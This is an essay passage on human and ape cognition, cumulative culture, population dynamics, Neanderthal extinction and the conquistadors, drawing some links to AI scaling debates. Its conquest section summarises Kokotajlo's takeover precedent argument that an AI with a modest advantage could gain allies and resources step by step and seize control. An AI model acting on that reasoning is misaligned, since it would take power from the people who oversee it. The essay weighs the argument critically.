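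The researchers wanted to compare two explanations of the human mind. One is that humans simply have more general intelligence, in which case the children should have led by about as much on every kind of task. The other, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and use them to acquire most of their other distinctive abilities. It predicts that children too young for school will do about as well as apes on tasks with physical objects but much better on social tasks.

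The battery had 16 tasks and took each participant three to five hours. The physical tasks included following a reward as cups changed places, choosing the larger of two quantities, and working out from a rattle which cup held food. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze, and understanding what a person was trying and failing to do. The table shows the average share of correct responses.

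| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

"Theory of mind" means understanding what others perceive and intend. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts roughly this pattern. The largest difference by far is in social learning, where participants watched someone solve a simple but not obvious problem and then tried to solve it themselves.

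The averages make the contrast look clearer than it is. Chimpanzees beat children by 74% to 23% at using a stick to reach a reward, and this single trial makes up a quarter of the causality score. The children did better on the other three causality tasks. Without the stick task, they lead on causality by 80% to 63% and on the physical tasks as a whole by about 73% to 67%. Social learning rests on only three trials but makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's social lead falls from 38 percentage points to 20. Their lead is still clearly larger on social tasks than on physical ones, but the two species no longer appear equal outside the social domain.

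Herrmann and colleagues note the children's strength in causal tasks and offer another interpretation, that humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. They also acknowledge that humans designed and ran all the tests, so the children dealt with their own species and the apes did not. But they point out that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant effect of using a human partner rather than an ape. The children were also shyer than the apes, which should have put the children at a disadvantage.

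In a later, broader criticism of such comparisons, Laland and Seed ask whether young children can fairly be compared with chimpanzees of all ages, and whether captive animals show their full abilities. They also point out that a low score on a social task may reflect poor working memory, weak self-control or a lack of motivation rather than poor social understanding. Herrmann and colleagues tested the general-intelligence explanation by looking for an equal lead on all kinds of task, but a general advantage could still be small at two and a half and grow as the brain develops, or it could help more with some tasks than others.

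### Practice and the chimpanzee memory test

A well-known experiment reported in 2007 seemed to show a young chimpanzee beating university students at a purely mental task. Numerals flashed briefly on a touchscreen, and the player had to touch where they had been, in the right order.

The chimpanzee had practised far more than the students. Laland and Seed report that when other researchers gave students equivalent training, the students substantially outperformed the chimpanzee. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) describes a year of training in which chimpanzees did 50 trials a session, four times a week, or about 10,000 trials in total. The chimpanzees generally performed within the human range with five numerals, but with six they got 65% right and people got 80%.

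The result is still impressive, but it isn't evidence that chimpanzees have better working memory than we do. Practice may also explain some of the human lead in social learning, since a German child has spent two and a half years among people who demonstrate things and point at them.

Apes raised by humans do better on cognitive tests than other apes, which suggests that upbringing matters, but they remain far behind humans. In one long study, a similar upbringing did not make up for the biological difference between a child and a bonobo. Researchers trained both from infancy to communicate with a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing that began when they were about two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 meaningful units, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15.

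### More capacity or a more social mind

Cantlon and Piantadosi think the crucial difference is that humans have a greater general information capacity. They define this as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as memory, attention and learning. In their view, a genetic increase in this capacity was enough to produce everything distinctive about human thought, without any special adaptation for language or social life.

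Their argument depends on the idea that holding more items in mind can make a different kind of learning possible. An animal that can hold four items in mind can notice that AB repeats in the sequence ABAB, and can then predict what comes next however long the sequence gets. An animal that can hold only three sees ABA, in which no pair has repeated, so it can memorize what it sees but can't discover the rule. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this with a computer model that searches for a rule shorter than the data it describes. Sequences of fewer than four or five items generally had no such rule. Many tasks that people can do and apes struggle with, such as analogies and nested grammar, also require combining at least four elements.

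This account explains why humans have an advantage in tasks that are neither social nor linguistic. In one experiment, chimpanzees and children aged three to five had to pick the odd one out of three wooden objects. The chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy, and the children needed 203. Evolution is unlikely to have prepared either species specifically for this task. The account also fits what the bonobo understood. The bonobo could distinguish putting water in the coke from putting coke in the water, so it had some grasp of word order, but it had trouble with requests to fetch two things.

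Cantlon and Piantadosi explain the gap in social learning in the same way. A learner who watches someone else has to keep up with them and remember what happened, which is harder than exploring alone. In one puzzle-box experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages by watching others, but only the children learned the third.

Some differences are harder to explain by capacity. If a demonstrator taps a box for no reason before raking out a reward, children copy the tap and chimpanzees leave it out. Leaving it out takes at least as much capacity as copying it. Children seem to expect adults to show them things worth knowing, and that expectation is useful when many tools have workings nobody can see. Five-year-olds also keep working on a joint task until each has a reward, whereas apes stop once they have their own.

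Children are also less impressive when they have to invent something alone. Laland and Seed report that children don't seem to outperform other flexible tool users at making tools until they are eight or nine. One test is to bend a wire into a hook, which a crow has managed. This favours the cultural intelligence hypothesis, because young children already use many tools they learned about from others. If greater capacity had made each child a much better inventor, that advantage should appear earlier.

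Laland and Seed conclude that no single trait explains the difference. Humans are strong in many areas, and each ability helps the others develop. Language makes it easier to learn about tools, for example, and understanding other people's intentions makes it easier to learn language. On this view, capacity limits how complicated a lesson a child can absorb, while social motivation and skill determine how many lessons the child gets and how closely the child follows them.

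The evidence supports this combination better than either account alone. Laland and Seed found little sign in behavioural experiments that humans are vastly better at general-purpose thinking, though they consider it plausible given the differences in the brain. Cantlon and Piantadosi have since made a stronger case for it, based on learning speed and memory. But they acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly and experiments still need to test whether it causes the cognitive differences. Until someone can measure capacity independently, it is too easy to explain any human advantage by saying the task must have required more of it.

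### What this implies about scale

If the capacity account is right, making a mind larger can give it new kinds of ability, and its performance on particular tasks can improve suddenly. Cantlon and Piantadosi see a parallel in neural networks, some of which do well on certain tasks only once they have billions of parameters. They note that researchers dispute how to interpret this. On their account, the human break would be a threshold effect of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

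This doesn't mean that AI has another such threshold ahead. The threshold in the computer model lies at four or five items, and current language models can work with many thousands of words at once. Computer scientists have proved that a computer with more memory relative to the size of its input can solve more problems. The proof doesn't show that the additional problems matter to anyone, or that their value jumps at some point.

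The cultural intelligence hypothesis gives less reason to expect a leap from scale alone. A chimpanzee with three times as many neurons but the same social habits might be much more capable and still have nobody to teach it arithmetic. On this account, humans broke from other apes by gaining access to what others knew, and AI developers provide much of that access when they train a system on human writing. More scale could help the system learn more from the same material, but it would not repeat the change from learning mostly alone to learning from everyone else.

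If Laland and Seed are right that abilities strengthen one another, how much an AI system gains from being made larger depends on which ability is holding the others back. Enlarging it might then achieve little, while fixing one weakness, such as the poor long-term memory that Yudkowsky and Soares point to, could improve its performance in many areas at once.

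## How culture turned a small difference into a large one

If humans broke from other apes mainly by learning from one another, a better brain should not have brought immediate success. Early humans had little knowledge worth copying, and it would have taken many generations to build up what makes a modern person so much more capable than a chimpanzee. The archaeological record fits this, since most of the gap in practical ability appeared long after our ancestors' brains had grown to roughly their present size.

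### When the gap opened

The table gives the main dates. The dates for stone tools made before 600,000 years ago and for Levallois flaking come from *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026).

| Years ago | Development |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools, at Lomekwi in Kenya |
| 2.9 million | Oldest known Oldowan tools, sharp flakes struck from a hand-held stone |
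| 1.8 million | First Acheulean tools, such as hand axes worked on both faces |
| 600,000 | Toolmaking starts to become much more complicated |
| 320,000–280,000 | Levallois flaking, in which the maker shapes a stone in advance to control the flake that comes off it |
| About 300,000 | Oldest fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens* |
| About 12,000 | Beginnings of farming |
| About 250 | Beginnings of industry |

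More than 99% of the time between the first known tools and today passed before anyone farmed. Oldowan toolmaking lasted over a million years, and so did the Acheulean. Life changed in that time, but hundreds of thousands of years could pass between one addition and the next. Key's list of additions includes bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, fire by 780,000 years ago at the latest, and wooden structures and spears by 400,000 years ago.

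Toolmakers seem to have kept their basic skills throughout the Oldowan. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make stone tools. This doesn't show that they built on one another's work, because a skill can survive for a million years without improving.

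Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make different stone tools to find out when improvements began to accumulate. Their sample covered 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites. They compared the counts with a baseline for what individuals can do without cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent. The baseline came from the tools of living primates, randomly flaked stones, and the efforts of modern people with no toolmaking experience. The table shows the ranges reported by ASU News in *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and by ScienceAlert in *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*.

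| Tools | Steps |
|---|---|
| Baseline without cumulative culture | 1–6 |
| Before 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago. That reliance could have started earlier, because the novices in the baseline had modern brains and may have managed more on their own than *Homo erectus* could, and because any early advances in wood or hide would mostly have rotted away.

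Going by these dates, success lagged behind improvements in the brain. On Herculano-Houzel's estimates, *Homo erectus* already had about twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee, yet its tools were hardly better than what a modern novice can work out alone. *Homo sapiens* then lived for well over 250,000 years without farming. Even 100,000 years ago, humans were clever and had good spears, but they were still fairly rare, and little about them suggested that they would later build cities.

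Culture also helped shape the brain, so we can't assume the biological difference came first and caused everything else. Key describes a loop in which tools gave hominids better food, which supplied energy for larger brains, which in turn made more difficult kinds of hunting and toolmaking possible. Some of this is conjecture, since there is almost no ancient DNA from the period. If it is right, culture caused part of the small biological change.

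### A revolution 50,000 years ago?

Some archaeologists place the decisive change much later. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) describes a shift between about 45,000 and 35,000 years ago towards standardized toolkits, tools of antler and ivory, elaborate shelters, art and ritual burials. The archaeologist Richard Klein attributed this shift to a genetic change about 50,000 years ago that altered the brain, perhaps by making fully modern language possible. If Klein were right, that genetic change would be the best historical example of a small biological change with sudden and enormous effects.

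Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected this account in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They argued that archaeologists had wrongly generalised from Europe to the whole species. This behaviour looks sudden in Europe because modern humans brought much of it with them when they settled there. In Africa, its components appear tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in place and time. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that Africans assembled these components gradually and later carried them to other continents.

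Lewis and Laland's own survey includes abstract art, blades, barbed bone points and shell ornaments from African sites 65,000 to 90,000 years old. In *78,000-year-old record of Middle and Later Stone Age innovation* (2018), Shipton, Roberts and colleagues found that new tools and ornaments appeared piecemeal at a cave in Kenya, not in a single revolution. The change may not have come all at once outside Africa either. In *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition* (2024), Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues found that toolmakers in southern Jordan began to get much more cutting edge from their stone only some time after the transition had begun.

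A genetic change could still have mattered, but the African finds remove the main reason to date one to 50,000 years ago. The African record is also uneven. Southern Africa's finely worked Still Bay points, for example, appear only between about 77,000 and 70,000 years ago. If people with modern brains could stop making such fine tools, their achievements must have depended partly on how well they passed on their skills.

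### How accurate copying keeps a skill alive

Suppose each person who knows a skill teaches it to one successor, who learns it correctly with probability *q*. The chain then has an average of 1/(1 − *q*) holders, including the first, by the same sum as for a reinvestment factor below 1. This gives 10 holders at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay about AI, uses the doubling between 90% and 95% to illustrate Lewis and Laland's point that a small gain in accuracy can have a large effect on culture. A longer chain gives more people a chance to improve the skill before it disappears.

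Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, showed that a skill will die out if everyone learns it from only one person and copying is imperfect. At 90% accuracy, a skill that everybody starts with would survive in 35% of people after ten generations and in about 0.5% after fifty. A survival advantage could make up for the losses, but at that accuracy the skill would have to lengthen its holders' lives by more than 11% to persist.

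A skill can last if it spreads through several people at once. If each holder teaches *n* learners, and each learner acquires the skill with probability *q*, then each holder produces an average of *nq* new holders. The number of holders grows only when *nq*, the skill's reinvestment factor, is above 1. With two learners each, 1,000 holders would dwindle to about 130 in a hundred generations if *q* were 49%, but would grow to over 7,000 if it were 51%. This is only an illustration, because it treats all learners alike and assumes there are always more people to teach.

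Enquist and colleagues derived the same condition for a population of fixed size, where *n* is the number of people each learner tries to learn from. Their equation also gives the share of the population that ends up with the skill. With two teachers for each learner, the share is as follows.

| Accuracy of copying | Share of people who have the skill in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | 0% |
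| 51% | 8% |
| 55% | 33% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 99% |

This is a threshold effect, although the share of people with the skill rises steeply from zero rather than jumping. The threshold also depends on the number of teachers. With ten teachers, 23% accuracy is enough for 90% of people to have the skill. Our ancestors could therefore have crossed the threshold by copying more accurately or by living in groups where children had more people to learn from.

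Nobody knows where humans and chimpanzees fall on this table. Lewis and Laland said in 2012 that there were no data on how accurate social learning typically is in different species. Enquist and colleagues write that accuracy as high as 90% is rare in humans. They put the error rate of birdsong, one of the most accurate animal traditions, at 15–25% per generation, even though birds learn from several tutors. People probably keep their skills mainly by having many chances to learn them, so we shouldn't read the 95% and 99% in the chain example as measurements.

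### From keeping skills to improving them

Lewis and Laland simulated how a group could go from keeping simple skills to building complex ones. Each group started with two of ten possible basic skills. At every step, it gained another basic skill, combined two skills, modified one or lost one. They ran the simulation for 5,000 steps with many different rates for these four events. A lower rate of loss represented more accurate copying.

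The rate of losing skills mattered most. On its own, it accounted for 75% of the variation in how rich and complex the culture became, compared with 30% for the rate of combining skills and 10% for the rate of modifying them. The rate of inventing basic skills from scratch had no significant effect. Culture could not build up when more than half the steps were losses, but it grew dramatically as that share fell from 50% to 40%.

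The threshold of one half follows largely from the set-up, since every step that wasn't a loss could add a skill, and the total tends to grow when gains outnumber losses. We can't infer from the threshold how accurately our ancestors needed to copy. The finding that loss matters most is more robust, because it held when Lewis and Laland varied all the rates independently.

Progress can speed up partly because skills can be combined. Ten skills can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Most pairs are useless, but a spear with a stone point needs only someone who knows about spears, stone points and glue. In Lewis and Laland's model, the number of skills could grow exponentially when combination and modification were common, but it levelled off when groups relied mainly on inventing new basic skills. A group that loses fewer skills has more to combine, so it can become far more inventive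 even if its inventors are no cleverer.

One possible reason other species haven't crossed the threshold is that accurate copying becomes useful only when others already know things worth copying. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that already learned from one another could develop cumulative culture once copying accuracy exceeded about 85%, while those that started out learning mostly alone needed nearly perfect accuracy. The model was designed to make social learning hard to evolve, which may exaggerate the difference. But if something like this model is true, chimpanzees could be fairly close to humans in ability and still have no easy way to develop cumulative culture.

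### Population size and the Tasmanian case

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) proposed that the number of people who learn from one another also determines which skills a group can keep. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next person everyone copies. A larger group makes more attempts, so it is more likely to produce someone who matches or surpasses the previous expert.

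With the distribution of copying errors that Henrich chose, the average skill changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of learners, *α* is how far the most common result falls short of the expert's skill, and *β* is how much the results vary. The 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The table applies the formula to three skills of increasing difficulty, and measures everything in units of *β*.

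| How far a typical copy falls short | Change per generation, 500 learners | Change per generation, 5,000 learners | Smallest group that can keep the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1.8 | +4.1 | 83 |
| 7 | −0.2 | +2.1 | 616 |
| 9 | −2.2 | +0.1 | 4,550 |

If a group of 5,000 shrank to 500, the easiest skill would keep improving and the other two would start to decay, although nobody had become less intelligent. The benefit of a larger group is only logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in learners adds the same 2.3 units, but that can determine whether a skill grows or disappears.

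Henrich used the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. The mainlanders across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. The loss is clearest in the bone tools. One site had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago, and bone tools vanished about 3,500 years ago. Tasmanians may have used some of them to sew warm clothing, which also seems to have disappeared.

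The evidence for some other losses is disputed. Fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, which suggested that people had stopped fishing, but the bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites an archaeological review that argues against a general decline. Tasmanians lost simple bone tools, but they later made more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes.

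Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object to the model itself. It requires learners to copy the best person available, while studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. In the simulations, group size made no difference when learners copied a parent or did what most people did, and it mattered only within a certain range when they copied people at random. Vaesen and colleagues also point out that people who are losing a skill could practise more, trade for what they need, or accept a smaller catch of fish.

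Tests of whether larger populations develop more complex culture have given mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that larger populations had more varied and complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups, but comparisons of hunter-gatherers have not supported the idea. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory work, reports that cumulative culture is more likely with teaching or language, and in larger or partly connected groups. But in a paper-plane experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, the planes flew further over successive generations when each person saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four, perhaps because there was too much to remember.

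So population size alone can't explain the human break from other apes. The better-supported part of Henrich's idea is that a group can lose a useful skill without any change in its members' brains. It is still unclear how much that depends on the group's size and how much on who teaches whom.

### Cumulative culture in other animals

Chimpanzees have culture in the sense of traditions they learn from one another. Lewis and Laland cite a survey that found 39 such behaviours, each common in some groups and absent from others. Laland and Seed report toolkits of about 20 types of tool, with up to five used for a single task. But one clever chimpanzee might have been able to invent any of these alone, in which case nothing has accumulated.

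Two experiments in 2024 tested whether animals could learn from others what they couldn't invent. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bees a box of sugar water that they could open only by pushing aside a blue tab and then a red one. Pushing the blue tab brought no reward. Bees without a demonstrator failed to open the box even after many days. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step. A third of the untrained bees that watched them learned both steps without ever being rewarded for the first.

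In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues tested 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to hold open a drawer, put a ball in it and push it shut. None of them worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one member of each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill over the next three months.

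These results count against the claim that only humans can learn by observation what they could not discover alone. Bumblebees have roughly a million neurons, so this kind of learning evidently doesn't require a large brain. But people supplied the inventions in both experiments. In a natural tradition, some member of the group would have to find each improvement, and others would have to keep it long enough for somebody to build on it.

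The best natural evidence for gradual improvement in animals comes from the routes they travel. According to *Complex foraging behaviours in wild birds emerge from social learning*, hoofed animals and cranes reintroduced to the wild slowly regained migration routes, which became straighter and better suited to the landscape over generations. Pigeons also improve their routes when they fly in pairs whose members change. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduced this improvement with simple simulated agents, so it doesn't require sophisticated thought or communication.

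A route can only get so straight, however. Human improvements often open up new things to improve. Metalworking led to better ploughs, for example, which let farmers feed more metalworkers. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that this open-endedness is what distinguishes human culture. They say other animals do accumulate some knowledge but soon run out of ways to add to it.

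### The loop between people and ideas

The ploughs are part of a larger feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) adds that large populations are less likely to lose complex technology by chance. Ideas can also spread without being used up. Every farmer who hears about a plough design can use it, even though each plough can work only one field at a time.

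In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer looked for this loop in population estimates going back a million years. According to Ord's summary, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated after the last ice age. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. That fits the idea that more people produce more inventions, but there are only a few such regions, and they also differed in their crops and animals. The prehistoric population figures are also rough guesses.

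If the growth rate keeps rising in proportion to the population, the population becomes infinite at a finite date. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated that date in *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (1960), the forecast that Thorstad cites. They modelled past population as 179 billion/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99, where *t* is the year. The table compares the formula's predictions with the actual population.

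| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For decades after 1960, the population was slightly larger than the formula predicted. Someone checking the forecast in 1980 would have seen no sign in the population totals that it was about to fail, although the growth rate had already peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s. The growth rate has since fallen below 1%, and about 8.3 billion people were alive on the predicted Friday.

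Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because food ran out. The average fell from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two now. Fewer children were dying, more girls went to school, contraception became easier to get, and raising a child became more expensive. Technology continued to improve, but families increasingly used the gains to live better rather than to have more children. The loop weakened because greater wealth no longer led to as much population growth, though the supply of ideas kept growing.

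The formula would have failed soon even if families had stayed large, because technology can help more children survive but can't make them grow up fast enough. The formula required population growth of about 6% a year by 2010 and 14% by 2020. If every woman raised eight children to adulthood and a generation took 27 years, the population would quadruple each generation, which is only about 5% a year.

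## Differences among humans and their effects in history

If humans owe most of their lead over chimpanzees to what they learn from one another, large differences in success should also appear between people whose brains hardly differ. They do. The best-known cases are the disappearance of the Neanderthals, the conquests of the sixteenth century and the careers of a few extraordinary scientists. In each case, people may infer a difference in minds from the difference in results, as they do when they compare humans with chimpanzees.

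### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for over 300,000 years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Brain size can't explain their disappearance. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average volume of 1,415 ml inside 25 adult Neanderthal skulls, while *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* gives about 1,350 ml for *Homo sapiens*.

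The traditional explanation was that the newcomers were smarter. Neanderthal skulls are longer and lower than ours, and researchers used their inner shape to estimate the size of different brain regions. Some inferred that Neanderthals had poor language, weak planning and an unremarkable memory (Cottier, 2026, *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*).

Tom Schoenemann and colleagues tested that inference using brain scans of 100 Han Chinese people and 100 Americans of European ancestry. In nearly 70% of brain regions, the average volumes of these two groups differed more than those of Neanderthals and early modern humans (Live Science, *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*). Experts don't consider such differences between living populations evolutionarily significant, so they have little reason to treat the Neanderthal differences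 as significant. Schoenemann adds that brain anatomy is only very weakly correlated with mental ability. The study removes one argument for Neanderthal inferiority, but brain volumes can't show how the brains were wired.

The archaeology is similarly indecisive. Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, reviewed claims that modern humans had advantages such as better weapons and hunting methods, and found the archaeological records of the two groups too similar to explain the Neanderthals' extinction. Others still see a difference, including the palaeontologist Chris Stringer, who is quoted in *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* as saying that the gap has narrowed but not closed.

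A gene called TKTL1 briefly seemed to provide a biological cause. Nearly everyone alive has a version that differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern version made developing brain tissue produce many more of the cells that generate neurons, and suggested that it had helped enlarge the frontal lobe. This would have been a strong example of a tiny biological change with a large effect.

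But a few living people carry the old version. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* (Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues, 2025) found 62 carriers among about 450,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a medical database. Five unrelated carriers had brain scans, and their frontal lobes mostly fell within the middle half of the range for 2,145 people without the variant. The gene is on the X chromosome, so a man who inherits the old version has no modern copy to compensate. Four of the nine such men whose education the researchers examined had degrees. Five scans can't rule out a modest effect, and these people's other genes are modern, but an effect as large as the laboratory work implied should have been visible.

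Many specialists now favour population-based explanations for the extinction of the Neanderthals. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 researchers to rate possible causes from 0 to 6. Small population size scored highest, at 4.44, followed by climate at 3.20 and modern humans' social advantages at 3.19. Cognitive advantages scored only 2.19. These ratings are opinions, but simulations also support population-based explanations.

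Archaeology's *New Thoughts on the Extinction of Neanderthals* (2017) describes a 2017 model in which neither Neanderthals nor modern humans had any advantage, and modern humans kept migrating into Europe. Neanderthals usually died out within 12,000 years. The model required one species to die out, so it can explain which one disappeared but not why they couldn't both survive.

A more detailed simulation from November 2026 included climate and food supplies. Neanderthals survived in 98% of runs in which *Homo sapiens* remained scarce, even when the environment changed severely, according to Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026). Their chances fell sharply when modern humans multiplied and spread, and this decline didn't require better technology or direct fighting. Isolated bands were the most vulnerable. The simulation also suggested that modern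 humans could live at densities about 25% higher than Neanderthals, according to Infobae's *La expansión del Homo sapiens determinó la desaparición del neandertal* (2026). Better cooperation or planning could have contributed to this higher density, but the result doesn't depend on a cognitive cause.

Genetic evidence is mixed on whether Neanderthals lived in small, inbred groups. Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'* reports that European Neanderthals after about 65,000 years ago came largely from one lineage and were genetically very similar, which may have made them less able to survive disruption. But the 27 late Neanderthals described in Discover Magazine's *Neanderthals in Northwestern Europe Lived in Connected Communities* showed no sign of mating between close relatives, and late Neanderthals had no more harmful mutations than earlier ones. *Pathways at the Iberian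 crossroads* cites estimates of the European Neanderthal population from 5,000 to 150,000, so any model that depends on population size is uncertain.

One group can completely replace another even if the difference between them is small. If one group leaves 2% more surviving descendants per generation, its size relative to the other grows about 52-fold in 200 generations, or roughly 5,000 years. That 2% could come from cleverer planning, but also from warmer clothes, shorter gaps between births or friendlier neighbours.

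### Conquest and industry

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand soldiers when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, treats all three as warnings in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020).

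Kokotajlo was disputing the view that taking over the world requires first becoming more powerful than everyone else combined. The conquistadors started out far weaker than the empires they attacked. They used somewhat better technology and more experience of this kind of war to gain local forces and wealth, then used those to gain more. An AI with a modest advantage might do the same. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he reports that further reading hadn't changed his overall opinion.

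Disease was a major cause of the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, before the final siege, and killed the new emperor and a large part of the population. Another epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, whose sons had just fought a civil war over the succession when Pizarro arrived a few years later. Afonso had no such help, so disease can't be the whole explanation, but his conquests were also much more limited. Portugal gained forts and control of some sea routes, while the great inland states of Asia survived. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but Afonso failed to take Aden that year and secured Hormuz only in 1515.

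Local allies mattered at least as much. About 98% of Cortés's army was Indigenous, including many Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs. These allies saw the Spanish as a few hundred useful foreigners who had joined a Mexican war. We mostly know the story from the Spanish side, and Gardiner warns in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers justified the conquest by infantilizing the people they conquered. Anecdotes about gullible Aztecs are therefore poor evidence of how the Aztecs thought.

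Weapons explain how such a small group of Spaniards could be useful allies. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guesses that steel armour mattered most to Cortés, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, though he gives only a 20% chance that this exact order is right. None of the Spaniards had invented any of these things. The Spaniards also drew on decades of Spanish conquest in the Caribbean, and Pizarro had Cortés's example of taking an emperor hostage.

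None of this is evidence that some peoples are born cleverer than others. The conquerors' advantages came from knowledge, organisation and exposure to disease, and other peoples could use the same knowledge once they had it. The Mapuche of southern Chile, for example, took up horses, adapted their tactics and stopped the Spanish advance for more than two centuries.

The same goes for the industrial lead that some societies gained later. Historians still argue about why industry began in Britain, and point to cheap coal, high wages, practical science and political institutions. Technological leadership has also changed hands far too quickly for genes to explain it. China was ahead of Europe a thousand years ago. In under forty years, Japan went from having almost no modern industry to defeating Russia in a war. Korea was undivided until 1945, and average income in the South is now more than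 twenty times that in the North.

These cases support Kokotajlo's narrow point that a small group can win control of a much larger one. They also weaken premise 4 of the human–chimpanzee argument, which attributes the practical gap between the species to changes in the brain. One society can have steamships while another has canoes, even though their people have the same kind of brain, so a difference in achievement can't by itself show how different two minds are.

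### Von Neumann's brain

Differences between individuals are harder to attribute to culture. Von Neumann helped found game theory, gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical foundation and shaped the design of the modern computer. He did this with a brain of roughly normal size and genes nearly identical to anyone else's. Some people conclude that the step from an ordinary mind to an extraordinary one is very small, and that AI will therefore pass through the whole human range very quickly.

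Scientists' output varies enormously. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted scientists' publications and found that the number of scientists with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*², so for every hundred who publish one paper, about 25 publish two and one publishes ten. Much smaller differences in ability can produce differences this large. The physicist William Shockley pointed out in 1957 that a successful paper requires many things at once, such as choosing a good problem, solving it and writing up the result. If eight such factors multiply, someone who is 50% better at each will produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much.

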